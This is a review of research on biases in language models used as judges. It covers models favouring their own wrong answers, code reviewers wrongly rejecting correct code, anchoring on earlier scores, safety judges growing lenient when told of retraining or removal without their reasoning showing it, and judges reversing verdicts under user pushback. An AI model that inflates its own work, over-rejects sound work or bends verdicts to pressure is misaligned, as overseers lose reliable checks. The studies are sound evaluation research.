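The most direct evidence of commitment comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the assistant, which is the model itself. This makes it possible to change the apparent author of a piece of code without changing the code. Khullar and colleagues used three formats:

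- Baseline: the patch appears in the user's message, in a new conversation, with a request to rate it.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the assistant's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper's stated total is ten, but its list has eleven). For the test of code correctness, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and rated them on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. The researchers then ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked.

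When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, narrowing the gap between them. Part of the difference in increases may be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already scores 9 has little room to rise.

Neither yes-saying nor leniency of a constant strength explains this result well, because both should affect the baseline ratings too. A uniform rise in the ratings also would not lower the AUROC unless many of them reached the top of the scale. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation as well, because GPT-5 separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly when they appeared in the user's turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn format, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The format therefore lowered the AUROC mainly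 when the model had actually written the code. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own output.

Merely telling the model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In the baseline format, a model's average ratings typically differed by less than 0.5 points out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, attributed it to another model or named no author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Both checks used risk ratings of patches with security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about correctness ratings.

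Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts when models rated the risk of their own actions. Lower risk ratings are more favourable, and the ratings fell. If models simply preferred high numbers when rating their own work, risk ratings would have risen along with correctness ratings. This is the closest the study comes to testing a reversed form, although "How risky is it?" is not the exact opposite of "How correct is it?"

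As another control, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, chose one, and rated all the options again. The chosen option's rating rose more than the others, although the effect was weaker and less consistent across models than it was for code. A general rise in ratings would have lifted every option equally, so the result fits commitment better than yes-saying.

Two experiments that did not use a yes-or-no question are consistent with this. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they could not. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct errors in their own output with how often they correct errors presented by someone else. On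 average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they would have corrected if someone else had presented them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this rate by 89.3%. The paper suggests that training data contains few examples of self-correction. If so, the failures would come from what models have learned to write rather than from a belief that the answer is right.

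### A model's own errors and other models' errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for a model's own errors that the conversation could not have caused. The study tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged proposed answers in a new conversation, with no indication of who had written them. The prompt asked whether the answer was "CORRECT or INCORRECT".

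On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true-accept and true-reject rates, was about 55%, which implies that they accepted about 81% of their right answers. They therefore barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The high acceptance rates could reflect leniency, a preference for the word "correct", or a preference for the option that the prompt listed first.

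To test whether authorship mattered, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, producing 122,364 judgements of 20,394 answers. Their statistical model allowed for some judges being more permissive and some models making more convincing errors. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A judge that would accept half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

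A constant tendency to say "correct" would apply to all the answers, so it cannot explain this excess. Commitment to an earlier turn cannot explain it either, because the judge saw none. The model's weaknesses are a more likely cause, since whatever made it misread a scan the first time could also make the misreading look right the second time. Jin and colleagues add that the style of the answers may contribute. In the code experiment, GPT-5's near-perfect baseline ratings indicate that such weaknesses were not the main problem. Two different mechanisms can therefore lead a model to accept its own errors.

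If a judge were simply biased toward its own writing, it should favour its correct and incorrect answers equally. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The table shows how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, in percentage points after adjustment.

| Judge | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers | Difference |
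|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.95 | 13.14 | +0.80 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 35.96 | 9.99 | +25.97 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 5.75 | 12.87 | −7.12 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 13.00 | 14.02 | −1.01 |
| Lingshu-7B | 18.66 | 4.79 | +13.88 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 18.09 | 8.05 | +10.04 |

The average difference is 7.09 points (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97), which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that judges favour their own answers more when those answers are wrong. The experiment establishes that these models favour their own answers, but it is only weak evidence that they favour their own wrong answers more. Without Gemma-4-E4B, the average difference would be about 3.3 points. Judges also accept most right answers whoever wrote them, which leaves less room for them to favour their own right answers. Odds ratios partly allow for this, and on that scale four of the six judges showed no additional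 favour for their own errors. None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The result of one smaller test looks very much like yes-saying. Jin and colleagues took cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer but had given a different one when it solved the problem again. They proposed the second answer in place of the first. In 68 of these cases, one answer was yes and the other was no, for example when asked whether a scan shows a fracture. The model accepted both answers in 63 of the 68.

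However, only the proposed answer changed, while "CORRECT" remained the accepting verdict. A lenient judge that rejects an answer only on clear evidence against it would also accept both answers, and if asked, it would decline to call either incorrect. The sample also overstates the rate for ordinary answers, because it contains only cases where the model had produced two conflicting answers and already accepted one.

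### Four outcomes of a self-check

A self-check can accept a right answer (a hit), reject a right answer (a miss), accept a wrong answer (a false alarm) or reject a wrong answer (a correct rejection). Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) sorted the self-checks of Gemma 3 27B this way in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer in a new prompt, under the label "Your answer", and asked it to verify the answer with a single letter, Y or N.

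| | Y | N |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 68% | 32% |

Sensitivity (d′) was 1.67, so the model could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Its criterion (c) was −1.34, so it was strongly biased towards answering Y.

Some bias towards Y is sensible when three quarters of the answers are right. In the standard signal detection model, the criterion that produces the most correct verdicts is

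c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of right answers. With p = 0.755 and d′ = 1.67, this gives −0.67, half the bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured. A judge with that criterion would accept about 93% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones. The rest of the bias is excess acceptance, if both kinds of error are equally costly.

To see whether the bias was specific to the model's own answers, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. The criterion was −1.14 for Gemma's own answers and −0.14 for the unrelated ones.

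Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to self-generated answers at one point and to the difficulty of the evaluation elsewhere. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because three things changed together: the answers came from GPT-4o instead of Gemma, they were probably less convincing to Gemma than its own errors, and the label became "The candidate's answer". The change in the criterion is not independent evidence either, because acceptance of right answers stayed at 97% or more, so any fall in the acceptance of wrong answers would move the criterion towards zero.

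Gemma was also given a task where it had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. Its criterion for the neutral cases was +0.15, slightly towards N, which counts against a fixed preference for the letter Y. However, this figure excludes the other two categories, where Gemma accepted nearly all its answers.

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded Gemma's internal activations at the line break immediately after its answer, before it had read the instruction to verify. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted the later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 when it used only wrong answers. The instruction's wording cannot have affected these earlier activations, so most of the variation in verdicts between answers reflects an evaluation that Gemma had made before it read the instruction. The wording could still affect how good an answer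 must look before the model says Y. Running the same test with "Incorrect?" would show how much of the bias comes from the wording, but they used only the positive form.

The bias matters because the verdict strongly influences whether the model changes its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues asked for a final answer, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had marked N and only 27% of those it had marked Y. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

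### Solving the problem again

Models often check a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the results. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching small models to check and correct their own work, compared this method with "confirmative" verification, in which models were prompted to check an answer without solving the problem again. Both methods were tested on 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for each model's first answer. d′ and c were calculated from the published rates with the usual formulas.

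| Model and method | True-accept rate | True-reject rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, solving again | 87.3% | 67.0% | 1.58 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, confirmative | 77.3% | 78.2% | 1.53 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B, solving again | 90.2% | 67.4% | 1.75 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2 7B, confirmative | 76.2% | 70.1% | 1.24 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, solving again | 91.2% | 56.7% | 1.52 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, confirmative | 82.8% | 68.0% | 1.42 | −0.24 |

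Solving again biased all three models towards acceptance, and confirmative verification removed most of that bias. The main change was that the models rejected more answers, both right and wrong. Confirmative verification did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Qwen2 7B became noticeably worse at it.

Ma and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which was 73% to 80% for solving again and 58% to 66% for confirmative verification. The overall figures for confirmative verification are lower than its accuracy on either right or wrong first answers, so they cannot be an average of the two. They probably include checks of later attempts.

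Ma and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier solution influences its second attempt at a problem, which would be a form of commitment. The model may also make the same mistake twice without that influence. Jin and colleagues tested this on medical images by hiding the first answer. The second attempt corrected only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers, and in 76% of cases it repeated the error or was compatible with it. Accepting an answer when the two attempts agreed let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the data set, compared with 68% to 76% when the model was asked directly. Most of these false acceptances therefore require neither yes-saying nor commitment.

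The same error has a different effect when a model judges somebody else's work. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that first solved the problem and then used their own solution as a reference. They became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own solution was right, but when it was wrong, they could reject right answers that disagreed with it. When a model judges its own answer and repeats its original mistake, the two solutions agree, so it accepts the wrong answer.

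Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer, and if the two answers differ, it writes a question about the image that would settle which is right. It then answers that question without seeing either answer. Finally, it sees the two answers, unlabelled and in random order, and chooses the one that its observation supports. This check reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 71.0% to 39.5%, using an average of about nine requests per answer. Acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 81% to 62%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall. Balanced accuracy still rose by about six points. Because the last step is a choice between two answers, a preference for the word "correct" has no direct effect on it.

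### The missing experiment

Fully separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies both the wording of the question and the answer's apparent author. The same answers would appear either in the user's turn or in the model's earlier turn, and the question would be "Is it correct?" in half the sessions and "Is it incorrect?" in the other half. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no such experiment, although one may exist elsewhere.

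Existing studies each cover part of the design. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* places both right and wrong answers in the model's own turn, but asks only whether they are correct. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) gives a model a claim in one session and its exact opposite in another, and tests whether the two probabilities add up to one. Its claims are statements about the world, not the model's own answers.

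Each explanation predicts a different change when an answer moves from the user's turn to the model's own:

| Explanation | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying or leniency, equally strong for all answers | No change | No change |
| Commitment | More yeses | More noes |
| Yes-saying that is stronger for the model's own answers | More yeses | More yeses |

If the tester asks only the positive form, commitment and stronger yes-saying look the same. Asking both forms can separate them, because commitment would raise acceptance averaged over the two questions, while stronger yes-saying would raise the lean. The tester would also have to rule out reversal failure. A committed model that ignored the reversal would say yes more often to both questions, as a model with stronger yes-saying would. The first row needs a different comparison, because yes-saying produces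 a lean in both turns and leniency does not.

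## Prompts that suggest the verdict

An instruction can push a judge towards a verdict without negating or reversing anything. "Find the errors in this essay" takes it for granted that there are errors. Other instructions hint at the answer less openly:

- "Does this code work? If not, explain what is wrong and fix it" gives the judge more to do after a no than after a yes.
- "Is the answer Sydney?" names one candidate out of several.
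- "This is a revised version" implies that an earlier version was not good enough.
- "The last score was 2" passes on somebody else's verdict.

Testers check the effect of such hints by giving the judge the same material with and without the hint and comparing the verdicts. Reversing the question is a poor test here, and "find the errors" has no yes or no to reverse. If testers know which answers are right, they can measure the effect on the true-accept rate (q1), the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the true-reject rate (q0), the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

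### Code reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, showed five models a description of a short Python function and some code, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The tasks, more than 700 in all, came from three standard collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), and each had a correct version and a buggy one. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

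- Direct: answer yes or no.
- Explain: answer yes or no, then give a short reason.
- Full: answer yes or no; if no, explain what is wrong; if no, fix the code.

The table shows how much of the correct HumanEval code each model rejected.

| Model | Direct | Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
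| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Even with the direct question, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct functions. The full prompt raised that share for all five models on all three collections, by 4 to 52 percentage points. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect, raising false rejections in eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection and lowering them in six.

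The increase for Gemini may be due to chance. Jin and Chen ran the full prompt a second time for a later experiment. Gemini then rejected 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% of the correct code in the three collections, slightly less than with the direct question. The other four models again rejected more correct code than with the direct question.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a bad explanation could not have caused a rejection if the model followed that order. More likely, the instruction to explain affected the verdict. The full prompt gives further instructions only for a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its verdicts in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation described as correct.

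Across all the models, 48% of the explanations for false rejections claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short description can allow more than one reading. Jin and Chen never asked the reversed question, "Does the code fail to meet the requirement?", so their results cannot separate a tendency to answer "no" from strictness.

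### Better detection or a stricter threshold

A judge that is prompted to reject more answers will usually catch more faults, so a higher q0 does not show that it has become better at finding them. The judge in the earlier example accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.09. If "find the errors" changes these rates to 60% and 80%, the judge catches more faults, but its sensitivity is still 1.09 because only its threshold has moved. If q0 rose to 80% while q1 stayed at 80%, sensitivity would rise to 1.68, and the prompt would have helped the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

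The next table shows this test applied to Jin and Chen's results on MBPP, the largest of the three collections. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are calculated from the published error rates. A higher criterion means a stricter judge.

| Model and prompt | q1 | q0 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 65.3% | 89.7% | 1.66 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full | 60.4% | 92.3% | 1.69 | +0.58 |
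| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 41.5% | 93.4% | 1.29 | +0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full | 37.7% | 94.6% | 1.29 | +0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 25.3% | 96.4% | 1.14 | +1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 11.8% | 98.1% | 0.89 | +1.63 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, direct | 39.1% | 94.8% | 1.34 | +0.95 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, full | 25.7% | 95.7% | 1.06 | +1.18 |

The full prompt made all four models in the table stricter. It barely changed the sensitivity of Gemini and Claude and lowered that of Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o is not in the table because it accepted almost no buggy code under the full prompt, so its sensitivity can't be estimated well. Its q1 fell from 64.1% to 12.1%. On HumanEval, GPT-4o caught four more buggy functions with the full prompt but also rejected 77 more correct ones.

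A judge can also reject bad code for the wrong reason, and q0 counts that as a success. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by testing the fix the model proposed. Their program ran the original code and the fixed code on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, the program reversed the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, it kept the rejection. For GPT-4o on MBPP, this cut false rejections from 88.7% to 40.0%, while acceptance of buggy code rose only from 0% to 0.4%. However, the tests included MBPP's own, and a developer with good tests can run them without asking a model.

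Not all model judges are strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports judges with a q1 above 96% and a q0 below 25%. A prompt to look for faults might make judges like these more accurate even if it only moved their threshold for accepting an answer.

### "Does this have errors?" and "find the errors"

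*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) compares these two requests most directly. Six models looked for language errors in the same 123 passages, each containing three to seven errors. One prompt asked "Does this text have errors?" and another said "This text has errors—find them." The second prompt raised the average number of reported errors by about 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made no significant difference for the other four models. The difference may be small because both prompts also told the models to number each error and report the total, so even the neutral prompt suggested that there were errors.

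Telling the models how many errors to expect had a much larger effect. Yang gave a number two below the true count in one prompt and two above it in another. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number, close to the difference of four between the prompts. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but they were too low under every prompt.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when Yang asked the neutral question. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o repeated that correction and added five false ones, four of them for spaces that were not in the text. It still missed the other three errors. Stating the true number did not help the models correct much more accurately. On a subset of 83 passages, it raised their average score for matching the count by 0.22, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04,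 both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every passage in Yang's experiment contained errors, so it cannot show how often "find the errors" produces false alarms in sound text. It also has no "Is this correct?" condition. Hwang and colleagues illustrate their paired prompts with "Does this seem fine?" and "Does this seem problematic?" A judge can answer no to either question, but "find the errors" does not offer that option. An experiment that used all three requests on the same mixture of sound and faulty texts would provide the missing comparison.

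Some requests to look for faults do seem to uncover real ones. Yang cites a 2023 pilot study by Liu and Shah in which prompts aimed at specific errors worked better than a general request to review a scientific paper. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models wrote court rulings after reading a submission with a planted error. Telling them they had a duty to check raised the share of rulings that corrected the error from 9% to 25%. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve. But the models rarely adopted the error (in 2.9% of rulings overall), and the instruction did not change how often they did. The instruction may have made them mention errors they would otherwise have silently ignored.

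In these successful cases, unlike in the code reviews, the models had either a specific kind of error to look for or a record to check against. Simply asking for faults gives the judge no new evidence. Relevant examples can also help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), GPT-4.1 often flagged correct sentences in medical texts. Adding ten examples reduced these false alarms only modestly, but choosing examples that resembled the text reduced them substantially.

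*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, includes a check for its contributors. They correct the known error and ask the model again. If the model still reports an error, that is a false alarm, and it may not have detected the original error either.

### Questions that name an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested questions that name either the right answer or a wrong one. In one of their legal cases, a person wants to sue a large chain whose local branch has closed. The right category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones.

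| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right category | Is this a courts question? (Yes) | This is not a courts question, correct? (No) |
| Names a wrong category | Is this a consumer question? (No) | This is not a consumer question, correct? (Yes) |

Other versions changed the phrasing ("This is a courts question, right?") or added a reason favoring one of the categories. Nine open-weight models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered questions like these about law, finance and medicine without reasoning first.

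On yes-or-no questions, the models' average accuracy was between 52% and 61%. Half of the right answers were yes, so a model that always said yes would have scored 50%. No model answered every question about any single case correctly. Kim and colleagues present this as a gap between average accuracy and consistency, but the average accuracy was also poor.

The consistency test is also very demanding. An average case had about 63 yes-or-no questions, so a model that got 99% of them right, with random errors, would complete only about half the cases without a mistake. The negated questions make the test harder because "correct?" invites agreement, much as "Is it not correct...?" does. The score of zero is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a suggested answer sways a model.

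The multiple-choice questions are better evidence on that point. None of them was negated, and the models had to choose one of four options, so a preference for the word "yes" cannot explain the results. Average accuracy was 55% to 62% when the question named no option, 70% to 90% when it favoured the right one, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Depending on the model, 1% to 35% of cases had no errors.

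Smaller models followed the suggestion most. When the question named an option without giving a reason, Mistral 7B answered correctly 88% of the time if that option was right and 28% if it was wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%.

Adding a reason without naming an option did little harm. Even when the reason was meant to point to a wrong option, accuracy was 67% to 85%, higher than on the neutral questions. The reasons may have contained useful information about the case, or they may not have been very misleading. For a judge that sorts complaints, "Which category is this?" is therefore a safer question than "Is this a billing complaint?"

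### Revisions and earlier scores

Judges often see the same piece of work more than once, for example when a chatbot rewrites an answer until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether information about earlier rounds affects the next score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

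- No metadata: the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- Revision: the prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- Earlier score: the prompt also gave an attempt number and a previous score, chosen at random but always below the pass mark.

The earlier score lowered the average rating for all eight models compared with no metadata, although the drop for Llama 3.1 8B was indistinguishable from zero. The largest drops were 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. As a result, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Ratings of code reviews fell least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

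Two smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 give results for each condition. In the first, the model rated one piece of creative writing, which Kapetanovic and colleagues had picked because it showed a strong effect. In the second, it reassessed messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, and the third condition gave the old label instead of a score.

| GPT-4.1's verdicts | No metadata | Revision | Earlier result |
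|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the creative text | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.36 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 21.6% | 23.0% | 11.3% |

Calling the text a revision lowered its rating slightly but made almost no difference to the labels. Stating an earlier result had a larger effect in both experiments. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label given as the earlier result on 10% of the messages it had labelled correctly without metadata.

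Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its size. For the creative text, GPT-4.1 gave much the same rating whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. But in a test on a summary, each extra point in the previous score raised the new rating by about 0.27 points. The experiment never used a passing score, so it cannot show whether "the last score was 4" would raise a judge's rating.

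A judge that takes an earlier score into account may be behaving rationally. The models were not told that the scores were random, and a genuine score would be evidence about the text. But developers often mistakenly treat the new score as an independent second opinion.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the metadata removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages, but the summary's rating still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis of the summary increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the earlier result out of the prompt avoids the problem.

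### What the verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model they were judging. Three open-weight judges assessed 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The neutral system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three prompts each added one consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent removal for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

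The judges usually became slightly more lenient. In the largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of borderline harmful responses unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment. The researchers had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter.

The average effect was much smaller. In the published results, across all judges and framings, "unsafe" verdicts fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 0.5 points on those from WildGuard, another safety collection. In some of the WildGuard results, the judges became stricter. On HarmBench, the judges also called fewer of the safe responses unsafe, as they would if the framing had raised their threshold for calling any response unsafe.

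The cause is uncertain because each framing added a paragraph about a safety evaluation, while the neutral prompt had no paragraph of similar length. The extra text might have shifted the verdicts regardless of the consequence it described, which would also explain why the deployment framing did not make judges stricter. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts for words about the consequences and found none, so reading the judge's reasoning would not have revealed that the prompt had influenced its verdicts.

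### Pushback after the verdict

The hints so far all come before the judge answers, but a user can also object afterwards, which tests sycophancy rather than wording. In an early example, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, asking "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy by 5% to 25%.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, separates the effects of pushback from ordinary instability. Nine models judged difficult cases in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. To measure instability, the researchers repeated the prompt, added a random string of characters, or swapped the order of two arguments. These tests changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

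None of them reworded the question. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded it for 25 judges and compared the results with how often each judge agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

Pushback changed many more verdicts. In one condition of *Jagged Judges*, the user claimed for ten turns that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. By the end, the judges had changed 25% of their yes-or-no verdicts on toxicity and 71% of those on AI-written text. When other models argued against the verdict and adapted their arguments to the judge's replies, at least one of three persuaders changed it in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model when nobody objected, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

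Most of these figures are higher because the researchers chose difficult cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety collection, the claim about three reviewers changed 16% of verdicts, compared with 29% on the difficult sample.

When a judge changed its verdict, it moved away from the right answer in 56% to 63% of cases under the scripted objections and in 70% under the adaptive ones. These rates don't show that the objections were especially misleading, because if a judge is right 80% of the time, even random changes to its yes-or-no verdicts will be for the worse 80% of the time. A user who objects without new evidence should therefore expect to do more harm than good with any judge that is usually right.

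## How far survey remedies carry over to models

Survey researchers designed balanced keying, reversed items and split ballots for people, who get tired and remember the previous question. A model judge can answer thousands of questions without remembering any of them, but it may mishandle a reversal that most adults would follow. So some of these remedies work better on models than on people, and others work worse.

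### Balanced keying

A developer can balance a rubric by wording half of its criteria as merits and half as faults. As in a questionnaire, yes-saying cancels out only if it is equally strong on both halves. Otherwise, some of it stays in the score:

remaining bias = (surplus yeses on merits − surplus yeses on faults) / 2

If a judge answers yes 10 percentage points too often to questions about merits and 2 points too often to questions about faults, it will still score texts 4 points too high on a checklist with equal numbers of each.

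Balancing can also worsen the verdicts of an unbiased judge. The table shows how often Gemma 4 31B accepted the suggested conclusions in Hasan and colleagues' probability problems. Answering "no" to a negated question counts as acceptance, and the last row averages the rates for the negated and non-negated questions.

| Questions | Accepts conclusions that follow | Accepts conclusions that do not follow |
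|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7% | 2.0% |
| Negated | 76.1% | 62.8% |
| Balanced | 86.9% | 32.4% |

Gemma rejected nearly all the bad conclusions when it was asked only positive questions, but it would accept a third of them with a balanced set of positive and negative questions. How much balancing hurts depends on the wording. Gemma was almost always right when the pair was "valid" and "invalid". Its accuracy fell to 50% with "Does it follow...?" and "Does it not follow...?", because it got nearly all the negated questions wrong.

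Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier kind of balancing that needs no reversed statements. The researcher would reverse the response scale on half of the items, so that 5 means "strongly agree" for some and "strongly disagree" for others. Reversing the scale on every item did not help in their experiments, and they have not tested reversing it on half. The method should cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option. It would not cancel a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency would choose "strongly agree" wherever it appeared on the scale.

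### How often people misread reversed items

People often misread reversed items. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) measured how often people's answers to positive and reversed items fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. The rate averaged about 20% across four experiments and an analysis of published data. Yes-saying and inattention did not explain the pattern. Errors and response times both rose with the number of mental steps needed to compare the statement with one's own belief.

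*To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (Steinmann, 2024) reviews studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents as inconsistent. In one international survey, for example, an inconsistent pupil would agree both with "I usually do well in mathematics" and with a statement that mathematics is harder for them than for many classmates. The two main explanations call for opposite remedies. Reversed items help researchers find pupils who answer carelessly, but if pupils lack the reading skill to understand reversed items, the items create the errors and researchers should drop the items.

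The evidence suggests a lack of skill more than carelessness, but doesn't rule out carelessness. Across the 38 countries combined, fourth-graders were inconsistent more often than eighth-graders, although younger children tend to fill in questionnaires more diligently. Steinmann also describes an eye-tracking experiment from *Misresponse to survey questions*, by Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters. Some people in it looked longer at the negative items and still answered them inconsistently. Inconsistent pupils also do worse on tests, but this fits both explanations because careless pupils may be careless in tests too. Steinmann recommends using only positive items, especially for weak readers. Researchers who still want reversed items should choose clear antonyms.

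Misreading reversed items does not always affect the results much. Antoniou and Alghamdi (2024), in *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items*, found that about 9% of 4,515 Saudi eighth-graders answered positive and reversed items as though they were worded in the same direction. Removing those pupils raised the scale's reliability only from 0.820 to 0.837. Younger children make this mistake more often, and Antoniou and Alghamdi cite rates as high as 53% in grades 3 to 5.

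van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, object to reversed items on principle. A person who agrees with both "I feel fit" and "I feel tired" may be a yes-sayer, may have read carelessly, or may have misunderstood, and the answers do not reveal which. They examined 700 patients' answers to a balanced questionnaire about fatigue. Large conflicts appeared in an average of 5.4% of answers to items with similar content and opposite directions, and in 5.0% of answers to items with different content and the same direction. The gap is tiny, but if the reversals had caused no trouble, the first figure should have been clearly lower.

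Other specialists would keep reversed items. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, argue that these items help to control yes-saying and cover more of the subject, and recommend using them with caution. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for developing questionnaires, recommends using them sparingly and warns that a simple "not" is more likely to cause confusion.

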